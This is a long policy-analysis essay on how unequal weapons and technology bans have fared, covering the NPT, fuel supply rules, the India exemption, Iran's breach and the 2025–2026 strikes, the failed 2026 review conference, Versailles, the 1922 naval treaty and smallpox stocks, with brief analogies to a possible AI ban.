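Resentment of unequal treatment is hard to separate from self-interest. Most governments have accepted the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol, so they evidently did not think unequal treatment was enough reason to refuse. Brazil and Egypt, two of the treaty's most persistent critics, have not accepted them. Both say the rules are unfair, but Brazil also wants to keep its enrichment technology secret, and Egypt is reluctant to accept further obligations while Israel accepts none.

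## What happened when the rules were relaxed for some and enforced by force on others?

Brazil may enrich uranium because Article IV of the NPT sets no limit on making nuclear fuel. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed closing this option to countries that had not yet used it. He asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of nuclear exporting countries, to stop selling equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants.

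### A second dividing line

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need less than 5% and a bomb about 90%, but the same centrifuges can produce either. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.

In the 1970s, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter had already complained that the treaty let its members come so close to building a bomb, as Miller, Al-Assad and colleagues recount in *Nuclear Collisions*. Bush argued that countries could have nuclear power without making their own fuel, since they could buy it abroad. On this view, the right to peaceful nuclear energy does not include a right to carry out every step of the process.

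The proposal would have divided the non-nuclear-weapon states between those that already had enrichment plants, such as Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and those that had none, such as South Korea and Canada, which would have had to go on without them. As with the treaty's 1967 date, eligibility would have depended on what a state had already built, so latecomers could not qualify.

Opposition to the plan came from far beyond the treaty's usual critics. Several members of the suppliers' own group rejected it. Canada, which mines a large share of the world's uranium, wanted to keep the option of enriching it. A former American official quoted by Miller and colleagues said that developing countries saw the plan as a repudiation of the treaty's basic bargain. In 2005 the Iranian negotiator Naseri warned that it would make developing countries dependent on an "exclusive cartel" of fuel suppliers.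 Iran had an interest in saying so, but suppliers had shut it out of most of the nuclear market for decades. In 2010 the non-aligned states, a majority of the treaty's members, still rejected limits on "sensitive" peaceful technology.

South Korea's alliance with the United States did not make the restrictions on its nuclear program easier to accept. The two countries' nuclear cooperation agreement ruled out reprocessing, and Washington refused to lift that restriction when they began to renegotiate. The journalist Lee Byong Chul wrote that Koreans now saw the United States as a "Nuclear Gestapo" that had given their country second-class status. A new agreement in 2015 mostly postponed the question. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, Washington said it supported a process that would lead to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes.

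Some governments accepted the restriction when they got something in return. In its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. American officials hoped that other countries would do the same, but few buyers wanted to. In 2009 the UN Security Council adopted a milder version of Bush's idea in resolution 1887, which urged governments to tighten their controls on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

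Fuel banks were meant to make it less risky for countries to forgo enriching their own uranium. The IAEA opened one in Kazakhstan in 2017 and stocked it in 2019 with enough low-enriched uranium to fuel one large reactor. Russia keeps a similar reserve. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy from the IAEA's stock if its safeguards are in order, and it does not have to give up enrichment to qualify. The bank addresses the fear of a sudden cut-off, but not the complaint about status. The Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker had said in advance that a fuel bank would not be enough, and that countries using nuclear technology should have a say in decisions about it.

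The suppliers eventually gave up on a fixed list of which countries could have enrichment and reprocessing technology, and in 2011 they agreed on conditions for buying it instead. The buyer must be an NPT member in good standing, accept full safeguards, and have either the Additional Protocol in force or, as a concession to Brazil and Argentina, a regional inspection arrangement. Suppliers can still refuse a buyer that meets every condition, so the new rule may restrict trade almost as much as Bush's would have. But any NPT member can in principle qualify, which makes the rule harder to attack as discrimination. Neither rule could do much about smuggling, which is how Iran got its first centrifuges.

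### An exception for India

Four years after Bush's speech, the Nuclear Suppliers Group relaxed its rules for India, which is outside the treaty. Since 1992 the group had refused nuclear sales to any country that kept some of its nuclear facilities closed to inspectors, except the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. In 2005 the United States agreed to resume civil nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. On 6 September 2008 the group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from the 1992 rule.

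Supporters argued that three decades of isolation had not persuaded India to disarm and that more isolation was unlikely to. Under the deal, India would separate its civil plants from its military ones and open 14 of its 22 power reactors to IAEA inspection. India had also exported very little sensitive technology, and it repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the deal because it would bring more of India's programme under inspection. The Bush administration also wanted India as a partner as China grew stronger.

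Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the suppliers that held out for conditions, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. They gave way after heavy American lobbying and India's statement on testing. Other critics pointed out that imported fuel for civil reactors would free India's scarce domestic uranium for bombs. India made the deal harder to defend by stressing that its weapons programme remained unconstrained and that it would choose which plants to open to inspection.

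Many governments compared India's treatment with Iran's. Iran had joined the treaty at the start, and inspectors had visited its plants many times, but it faced sanctions and could buy very little. India had refused to join and openly had the bomb, but it could now buy reactors and fuel. Miller and colleagues report that this damaged the treaty's standing more than many people had expected. The comparison leaves out Iran's long record of concealment, which violated an agreement India had never made. Even so, the comparison made it awkward to ask loyal members for further sacrifices.

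At the 2010 review conference, the non-aligned states defended the treaty's rules against the United States. They could cite the decision on principles and objectives that the parties adopted in 1995 along with the treaty's permanent extension. Under that decision, new buyers should first accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities and make a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. American delegates answered that such decisions were not legally binding and that they would not revise the deal. They were right about the law, but their answer reduced the value of every other promise made at a review conference, including those that had helped to make the treaty permanent.

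The effects on other countries' conduct are harder to establish. China announced in 2010 that it would build two more reactors for Pakistan, which, like India, did not accept full inspections but, unlike India, had no exemption. China said an older agreement covered the sale. It had been supplying Pakistan for years, so the Indian exemption was probably more an excuse than a motive. Since 2009, Pakistan has also blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, arguing in part that the deal lets India build up its stocks. When India applied to join the suppliers' group in 2016, China prevented a decision and asked for common criteria for all countries outside the NPT.

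There is less evidence of damage among the treaty's members. None has left since 2008, and none is known to have started a weapons programme because of the exemption. Acceptance of the Additional Protocol kept growing, from fewer than 100 countries in 2008 to 133 in 2021, by CSIS's count. The penalty for staying outside the treaty had lapsed once a country became useful enough, as with Pakistan in the 1980s. But this didn't matter to most members, because they had neither India's strategic weight nor any plans for a bomb.

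### Iran's breach and the strikes of June 2025

Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in August 2002. The IAEA then found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for nearly two decades and broken its safeguards agreement many times. The agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran refused and faced sanctions. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme and suspended the sanctions, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later expanded its programme well beyond the limits.

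By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to IAEA figures in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). That is a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the material could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one. The EU told the agency's board that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty had produced so much highly enriched uranium, and that the material had no credible civilian use.

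On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, mainly because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News reports in *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States later joined in. Over twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The Security Council had not authorised the attacks. The treaty recognises the United States as a nuclear-weapon state, while Israel is outside the treaty and widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

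Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Parliament cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Some cooperation continued at first. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, Grossi told the board in a statement published by the IAEA (2025), but not to the bombed ones. The Security Council's old sanctions had also returned in September, over Iran's objections.

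A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz. The sides agreed on a ceasefire on 8 April. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear dispute and agree on the removal of sanctions, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Grossi said the memorandum gave his agency access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit inspectors, as Reuters reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). The deadline passed on 17 August without a settlement. In early September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran struck American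 targets in Jordan.

On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three countries voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. The Western sponsors said that the agency's statute required the referral after the finding of June 2025, and that the board had delayed it for more than a year to give Iran time. Their statement appears in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

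A referral in 2006 led to binding demands and sanctions. This time Russia and China, which can both veto any action by the Security Council, joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) therefore describes new measures as unlikely.

Iran says the attacks caused what others call its non-compliance. Its ambassador to the agency argued this in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025), and its foreign ministry repeated it after the referral. The dates support only part of this claim. The board made its finding a day before the first attack, and the finding concerned older matters, so the attacks cannot explain it. But inspectors lost access to Iran's main facilities after the attacks, and might well have kept it if the attacks had not happened.

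### What inspectors can see now

Between September and November 2026, IAEA inspectors visited only one Iranian site, the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. They had not entered any of the bombed facilities for almost a year and a half. On 7 December, Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had said the agency had no inspectors in the country and that Iran had the expertise to rebuild its damaged installations.

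Nobody outside Iran can verify what happened to the highly enriched uranium. Most of it is probably underground at Isfahan, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). Isfahan may also contain a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack. Diplomats think the plant is in a tunnel network that was among the targets, according to Reuters's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have never seen it. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to the agency's November report, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

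Grossi told the board in September that the agency could not carry out its safeguards duties at Iran's declared facilities (The Jerusalem Post). At the Security Council in October, he repeated his request for immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Western governments say Iran has no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. Iran replies that safe access to the bombed sites is impossible, and in November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

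Negotiations have made little progress. In November the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and stop enriching, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* (2026). This goes much further than the NPT, which doesn't limit enrichment or stockpiles of enriched uranium under safeguards. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that his country would submit to verification as part of a wider agreement. In early December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran was ready for either talks or another war. Eslami said the country's leader had not authorised talks.

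The strikes clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, at least at the plants that outsiders knew about. Inspections and sanctions had not prevented Iran from accumulating uranium enriched to 60%, so force arguably achieved something they could not. But the attacks also ended the routine inspections that other governments relied on to know how much of this uranium Iran had and where it was kept. Secretly using the stock to build a bomb would be easier now than when inspectors were measuring it. Whether the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb therefore depends on decisions in Tehran and work underground that outsiders can only partly observe.

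An AI ban could run into a similar problem. Bombing a data centre would destroy its chips, but a trained model is a file that the owners can copy elsewhere beforehand. The attack could also end the inspections that might have found the copies.

### Why Iran has not left the treaty

Members of Iran's parliament have called for withdrawal several times since the attacks. On 20 September 2026 they submitted a bill to the parliament's presiding board (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)). The bill's sponsor, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, argued that membership now only harmed Iran. Nine days later a deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament would consider a proposal to leave (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). In mid-November another member called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal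 a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)). But parliament is still waiting for the leadership to decide, and Iran remained a member in early December.

Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said with unusual frankness in September that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal and that, in his view, Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. He said that even announcing a withdrawal or debating one in parliament could harm the country further (Vetogate 2026).

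This makes strategic sense. A government that gave notice of withdrawal before it had a bomb would risk being attacked during the three months that Article X requires. Remaining a member also helps Iran argue that others have violated its rights, and gives Russia and China a reason to defend it. But if Ardestani's reasoning is common in Tehran, the treaty affects when Iran would leave more than whether it would build a bomb. The leadership may have other reasons for staying, and Iran officially denies wanting nuclear weapons.

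### The review conference of 2026

Shortly after the ceasefire, the treaty's members met in New York from late April to 22 May for their eleventh review conference. On the first day the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. Iran and its supporters wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on inspected nuclear facilities, while many Western delegations wanted it to express concern about Iran's breach of its safeguards agreement.

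The president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated a complete draft unusually early and then revised it four times. The draft shrank from thirteen pages to eight, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The table compares some of the earlier wording with the last version, using the United Nations account and *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026).

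| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Stressed urgency and mentioned a successor to New START | Called for "constructive dialogue" that could help later talks |
| Nuclear sharing with allies | Expressed concern about possible new arrangements | No mention |
| North Korea | Called for denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula | No mention |
| Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine | Cited the IAEA's five safety principles for the plant | General wording on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities |
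| Iran | Covered both its breaches and the attacks on its facilities | One paragraph in brackets, which marked it as disputed |
| Reports by the five nuclear-weapon states | Interactive discussion in every review cycle | Discussion in a private session, in the next cycle only |

The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. Russia's objections apparently led to the removal of the paragraphs on North Korea and Zaporizhzhia, which upset Japan, South Korea and several European states. The United States tried to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests, but most other members insisted on keeping that support.

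The disputed paragraph of the final draft called for a prompt return to compliance with safeguards and stated that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The United States insisted on that wording. Iran rejected it and objected that an earlier condemnation of the attacks had been removed.

The sentence went further than Article II, which forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons only while it is a member. The word "never" made no exception for withdrawal under Article X, and the sentence named only one of more than 180 non-nuclear-weapon states. Iran could therefore see it as a special rule for itself, drafted at the request of a country that had just bombed it. The American delegation could answer that Iran had brought this on itself by producing so much highly enriched uranium and refusing inspections.

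Viet announced that there was no consensus instead of putting the draft to the conference, which would have made either Iran or the United States reject it in public. Formally, nobody blocked the document. The American delegate said that his country had been ready to accept the last version and that Iran had held the other members hostage. Iran's delegate spoke of 168 students killed in their classrooms on the first day of the war, and accused the United States, Britain and France of violating their own duty to disarm.

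The United States then proposed adopting the section on improving the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China objected to picking out one part of the text. Iran also opposed the proposal, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The members did agree to hold the next conference in 2031, after an attempt by the Netherlands and others to bring it forward to 2030 failed.

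### Losing credibility while keeping members

This was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed. Viet called the outcome "disastrous for this regime", and the American delegate wondered whether the conferences were still relevant. Russia's delegate, however, said the conference had done its job of reviewing the treaty, and China's still called the treaty the cornerstone of non-proliferation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, noted that all legal obligations remained in force, but urged governments to take the failures very seriously.

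Elbahtimy, who watched the final day, rejects the argument that the treaty can do without agreed documents. Elbahtimy argues that treaties depend on political authority as well as law, and that members who cannot agree even on basic principles will invest less in the treaty. The final draft had become so weak that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer much cared whether it passed. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, likewise finds that members still praise the treaty but do too little to carry it out. But he also says a key reason the conference failed to reach consensus was that the United States insisted on including the sentence about Iran and leaving out any condemnation of the attacks. A different American government might not have insisted on this. In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran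 Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), he adds that a review conference could never have resolved the dispute over Iran's programme.

Chatham House recalls that the 1985 conference reached consensus even though nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq four years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union had decided to protect the treaty despite their rivalry. If states could agree on a document in those conditions, their failure to do so in 2026 may reflect relations among the great powers more than other states' willingness to forgo the bomb. Chatham House still considers the treaty's record on proliferation impressive, but it does not think the three failures to agree are a temporary setback.

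Nearly every state has remained in the treaty, which is evidence that it has value for them. Most have no nuclear programme to hide and would gain nothing by releasing their neighbours from the ban. But membership can mean little in a hard case. Iran is one of the 191 parties, yet the IAEA cannot account for its most dangerous material. If a few other capable states reduced their cooperation in the same way, the number of parties would stay the same.

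A government that feels threatened may also look at how three countries have fared. India never joined the treaty, built nuclear weapons and eventually received an exemption. North Korea left, built them, and has not suffered an attack like those on Iran. Iran stayed in, did not build a bomb, and went through two wars in less than a year. The comparison is imperfect, because North Korea could have devastated Seoul with ordinary artillery even before it had nuclear weapons, and Iran had broken rules that India never accepted. A frightened government could still conclude that it is in danger until it has a bomb, and that inspections prolong the danger.

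## How have other unequal bans fared?

Two attempts to keep a major power militarily weaker than its rivals collapsed within months of each other. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty that capped its battle fleet at three-fifths of the American one. In March 1935 Germany openly broke the limits the victors of the First World War had placed on its armed forces. A third arrangement, which leaves the last known stocks of smallpox virus to the United States and Russia, has lasted more than forty years with only occasional disputes.

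| | Germany, 1919 | Naval treaty, 1922 | Smallpox virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have more | The victors and other states | The United States and Britain | The United States and Russia |
| Promise to the others | General limits on arms would follow | No new American or British bases near Japan | Eventual destruction; access to vaccines and drugs |
| Justification | German guilt for the arms race | Existing naval strength | Research needs and the largest collections |
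| Outcome | Open breach in 1935 | Lawful notice in 1934, expiry in 1936 | Still in place; next review by 2029 |

### The disarmament of Germany

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men, abolished conscription and set up an Allied commission to check compliance. Germany could have no air force or submarines, and its navy could keep six ageing battleships and 15,000 men. According to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of historical sources, the German parliament accepted the treaty under threat of invasion and a continued blockade.

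In return Germany got a vague promise. The disarmament clauses were meant to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations", according to their opening words in Harvard Law School's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919). Germany had asked for a firmer commitment. It offered to give up conscription if the League of Nations admitted it at once as an equal and other states gave up conscription within two years, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army*.

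The Allies replied that Germany was to blame for the "colossal growth of armaments" and had to reduce its forces first, and that they hoped to reduce their own later (The Spectator, 1919). They said talks on a general reduction would open immediately, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *LATE CABLE NEWS GERMAN COUNTER PROPOSALS* (1919). Like Article VI of the NPT, the reply set a goal without a deadline. It also rested on a claim of German guilt that most Germans rejected.

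The League began to prepare a disarmament conference only in 1925, and the conference opened in February 1932. According to notes on the treaty in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the conference's main difficulties came from Europe's land armies. France would not cut its army without firmer guarantees against Germany.

Later in 1932 Germany stopped attending the conference. In December it agreed to return, after Britain, France and Italy declared that the conference should aim to grant it equality of rights within a system of security for all nations, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *THE WAR DEBTS TANGLE* (1933) reported. This wording postponed the dispute, since Germany could stress equality and France security. The German foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, was already hinting at another walkout if the practical proposals were unsatisfactory,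 according to a news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive.

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In October he took Germany out of the conference and the League, after the Western powers backed a plan under which they would not begin to disarm for about four years. In March 1935 he reintroduced conscription and announced an air force. Three months later Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy of up to 35% of the British Commonwealth's tonnage, and up to 45% of its submarine tonnage. This agreement replaced the naval limits of Versailles between the two countries. Germany renounced it in April 1939.

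Germany was demanding equality before Hitler came to power. Three days before Hitler took office, his predecessor, General Kurt von Schleicher, said that Germany would never sign anything that gave victors and vanquished different rights, according to the Manawatu Standard's *SECURITY FOR ALL* (1933). The German army had also secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union during the 1920s. Some rearmament was therefore likely under almost any German government.

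But Hitler wanted much more than equality. Speaking privately to senior officers on 3 February 1933, he raised the possibility of conquering new territory in the east, according to notes taken by one of them. No agreement among equals could have satisfied that ambition, so an earlier concession probably would not have restrained his government, though it might have kept a different German government within agreed limits.

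The grievance still helped Hitler. It made rearmament popular at home, and it weakened opposition abroad because many people in Britain agreed that the treaty had been unfair. *Locarno A Collection Of Documents*, a Nazi-era volume defending the regime, claimed that Germany had been peaceful all along and had to assert its rights because other countries had not met their obligations.

### The naval ratio of 1922

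The Washington Naval Treaty allowed every party some warships, so it set unequal quotas rather than a complete ban. It limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. American negotiators based these figures on the countries' existing fleets. All the parties wanted to save money, and Britain had already given up its pre-war aim of matching the next two navies combined.

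Many Japanese officers wanted 70% of American strength instead of 60%. Naval planners commonly assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 1.67 times as strong as Japan's at 60%, but only 1.43 times as strong at 70%. By that standard, the United States could expect to win a war in Japanese waters at the lower ratio but not at the higher one.

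In return for Japan accepting the lower figure, the three main powers agreed to leave their fortifications and naval bases in parts of the Pacific as they were, under Article XIX, which the National Library of New Zealand reproduces. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, saw little loss in this because he expected Congress to refuse money for major bases in Guam and the Philippines. Without such bases, the American and British fleets would have struggled to operate near Japan early in a war. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that Japan came out dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

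The agreement also depended on a Japanese leader who could impose it. Kato Tomosaburo, the chief delegate, was an admiral and the serving navy minister. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, he silenced the naval officers in his delegation by arguing that Japan needed good relations with the United States and sound public finances. His financial argument was strong because the treaty also limited the United States, which could afford to build far more ships than Japan.

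Kato died in 1923, and opponents of the ratio gained ground in the navy. The dispute became a crisis in 1930, when a treaty signed in London extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got equality in submarines and about 70% in several other classes, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted this against the advice of the naval staff. His critics accused him of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. That November a right-wing extremist shot him, and he died the following year. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and the navy's leaders later forced prominent supporters of the treaties into retirement.

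In 1934 Japan proposed replacing the ratio with one upper limit for all the main naval powers. The United States and Britain refused, and in December Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty, which expired on 31 December 1936. Japan had already walked out of a conference on a successor, and the Western powers agreed without it to limit battleships to 35,000 tons. In 1938 they concluded that Japan was building battleships above that limit and raised their own to 45,000 tons.

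Resentment of the ratio clearly mattered in Japanese politics, partly because the inequality of three to five was obvious, while the value of Article XIX needed explaining. But Japan's strategic aims had also changed. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japanese naval leaders had more reason to expect a war with the United States and less interest in a treaty meant to prevent one. A higher ratio might have strengthened the treaty's supporters, but it would not have settled the conflict over China.

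### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox killed about 30% of the people it infected, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011). A vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated it, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Laboratories still held samples. *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (Tucker 2009) reports that 74 laboratories admitted to having the virus in a 1975 survey. In 1978, an accident at the University of Birmingham in England infected two people and killed one.

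In 1980 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, urged countries to destroy their stocks of smallpox virus or send them to one of four approved centres. Britain sent its collection to the United States, and South Africa destroyed its own. By 1984 the only authorised repositories were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. Both had served as reference laboratories for the eradication campaign and had the largest collections. WHO could not check whether other countries had given up theirs.

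The two repositories were supposed to be temporary, but the date for destroying their stocks kept moving.

| Year | Decision | Date for destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | WHO's expert committee recommended destruction | End of 1993 |
| 1996 | The Assembly accepted a later date | 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | The Assembly allowed more research | End of 2002, unless it decided otherwise |
| 2002 | The Assembly extended the research | None |
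| 2011 | The Assembly reaffirmed that destruction should follow | None |
| 2024 | The Assembly supported further research | None; review in 2029 or sooner |

The delays began after Ken Alibek, a Soviet defector, told the CIA in 1992 that Moscow had produced tonnes of the virus as a weapon and that Vector, a Siberian research centre, had taken part. According to Tucker and Okutani's *Global Governance of “Contentious” Science*, Russia moved its official collection to Vector in 1994 and told WHO only afterwards. Russia kept its privileged position even though the Soviet Union had apparently used the same virus to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States came to argue that hidden stocks might exist in several countries and that it needed the live virus to develop drugs and vaccines against an attack.

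Few governments at first supported keeping the smallpox virus. In a survey of member states that WHO reported in 1999, one country opposed destruction and four were undecided. Of the nine experts whom WHO consulted that year, five wanted the virus destroyed by June, two wanted it destroyed later and two preferred to keep it. The United States nevertheless pressed for a postponement and won it, and India insisted that the research end in 2002 unless the Assembly voted to extend it.

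When the United States then sought an open-ended extension, Tucker said that India and Brazil would resent the American and Russian monopoly. KFF Health News' *Reversing Policy, U.S. Will Not Destroy Smallpox Stock* reports that the Clinton administration had told both countries in 1999 that it would support destruction once the research was complete. In 2006, 46 African states, supported by Jordan, Iran and Thailand, proposed a new deadline of June 2010. The United States, Russia and a few others blocked it. Tucker feared that a majority would force a decision in 2011, but the Assembly set no date.

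Opposition has weakened since then. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee now recommends by consensus keeping the stocks, and the 2024 Assembly endorsed this. A later WHO progress report is more cautious about the outcome. It says that member states "noted" the benefits of the research during outbreaks of mpox, a related disease, and that the results should be accessible to all and the work should continue.

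Unlike the five nuclear-weapon states, both privileged countries accept international inspections of what they keep. WHO teams inspect the sites every two years and publish reports. WHO's list of *Biosafety inspection reports* includes a visit to Vector in November 2025. The advisory committee, which has members from every WHO region, also reviews all experiments with the live virus.

The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026 (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). A letter published by Senator Tim Kaine's office warned that leaving would increase biosecurity risks, since WHO oversees both repositories. But a WHO team inspected the Atlanta laboratory that spring and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). The American government evidently saw some value in this oversight even after leaving the organisation.

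Inspectors can judge whether a laboratory is safe, but they cannot prove that nobody has taken a sample elsewhere. In 2008 Vector announced that it had thrown out 200 samples as useless duplicates, without letting WHO verify this. In 2014 staff at an American facility found 16 forgotten vials, six of which contained live virus (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2019). WHO personnel watched the vials being destroyed.

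### Why smallpox causes so little conflict

Most governments do not want the smallpox virus. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids every party, including the United States and Russia, from using it as a weapon, and an epidemic could spread back to the country that started it. A state without a stock is therefore not obviously vulnerable to rivals that have one. By the measure used for the NPT, it gives up almost nothing by complying.

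Countries that object to the remaining smallpox stocks have mostly asked for them to be destroyed rather than for a share of them. African and Asian countries suffered most from smallpox in the decades before eradication and fear that they would suffer most from an accident. In Scientific American's *World Health Organization to Decide Fate of Smallpox Stocks*, David Heymann, a former senior WHO official, said that many poorer countries saw research on the stocks as a potentially dangerous luxury. When WHO asked countries in 2007 about collections they had handed over, only one of the seven that replied still claimed to own its samples.

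States without the virus also benefit from some of the research, which has contributed to new vaccines and drugs, although poorer countries do not always get them quickly. In its 2019 *Statement on Smallpox*, Norway acknowledged the advisory committee's view that developing antiviral drugs still required live virus, but also raised the risk that someone might recreate smallpox with synthetic biology. Researchers had by then built the related horsepox virus from DNA, so destroying the two stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone.

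The lack of complaints does not prove that every country obeys. American intelligence agencies found circumstantial evidence that Iran, Iraq and North Korea might have had undeclared samples of the virus. A government that wanted it for a weapon would have good reason to hide its samples rather than complain in Geneva about unequal treatment.

### Value, promises and rivals

The three cases fit the idea that states tolerate inequality more easily when the forbidden thing is worth little to them. Germany and Japan had to accept limits on forces they considered essential to their security and ambitions, while hardly any government thinks it needs the smallpox virus. But the German and Japanese failures are not independent evidence, because both came after the Depression and under expansionist governments.

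Broken promises of equality had very different effects. Germany waited 13 years for the other powers to recognise its equality even in principle, and WHO's members have waited more than 30 for the destruction of the smallpox virus. Only the German delay became a major cause of conflict. Promises seem to matter most when the excluded state badly wants what it has given up. Japan had no such promise, but the naval treaty's fixed term allowed it to leave without breaking the rules and gave the treaty's opponents a date to work towards.

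A capable rival that gets the worse terms threatens an unequal ban more than many dissatisfied weak states do. Germany and Japan could both build the forces they wanted once they stopped cooperating, and nobody was prepared to stop them early. The United States and Russia, the two states most likely to challenge each other's monopoly on the smallpox virus, are both allowed to keep it. Russia would probably have objected much more strongly than India or Brazil if WHO had let only the United States keep the virus.

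Governments that see superintelligence as a source of power over their rivals would probably judge an exempt project much as Japan's navy judged the 5:5:3 ratio. If they came to believe that superintelligence would endanger its owner as much as anyone else, they would have less reason to want a share. They might then demand that nobody have it, as the African states demanded that nobody keep smallpox.

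## Has a single international owner of a dangerous or strategic technology ever been accepted?

No worldwide body has ever owned a weapons technology to spare rival states from having to trust one another with it. The United States proposed such an owner for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb. Ten of the twelve members of a UN commission approved the main principles, but the Soviet Union did not, and the body was never created. In 1964 a group of mostly Western countries created a joint owner for communications satellites and accepted that the United States would have 61% of the votes. Some proposals for an international AI project borrow from the atomic energy plan or the satellite organization.

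### Why inspectors would not be enough

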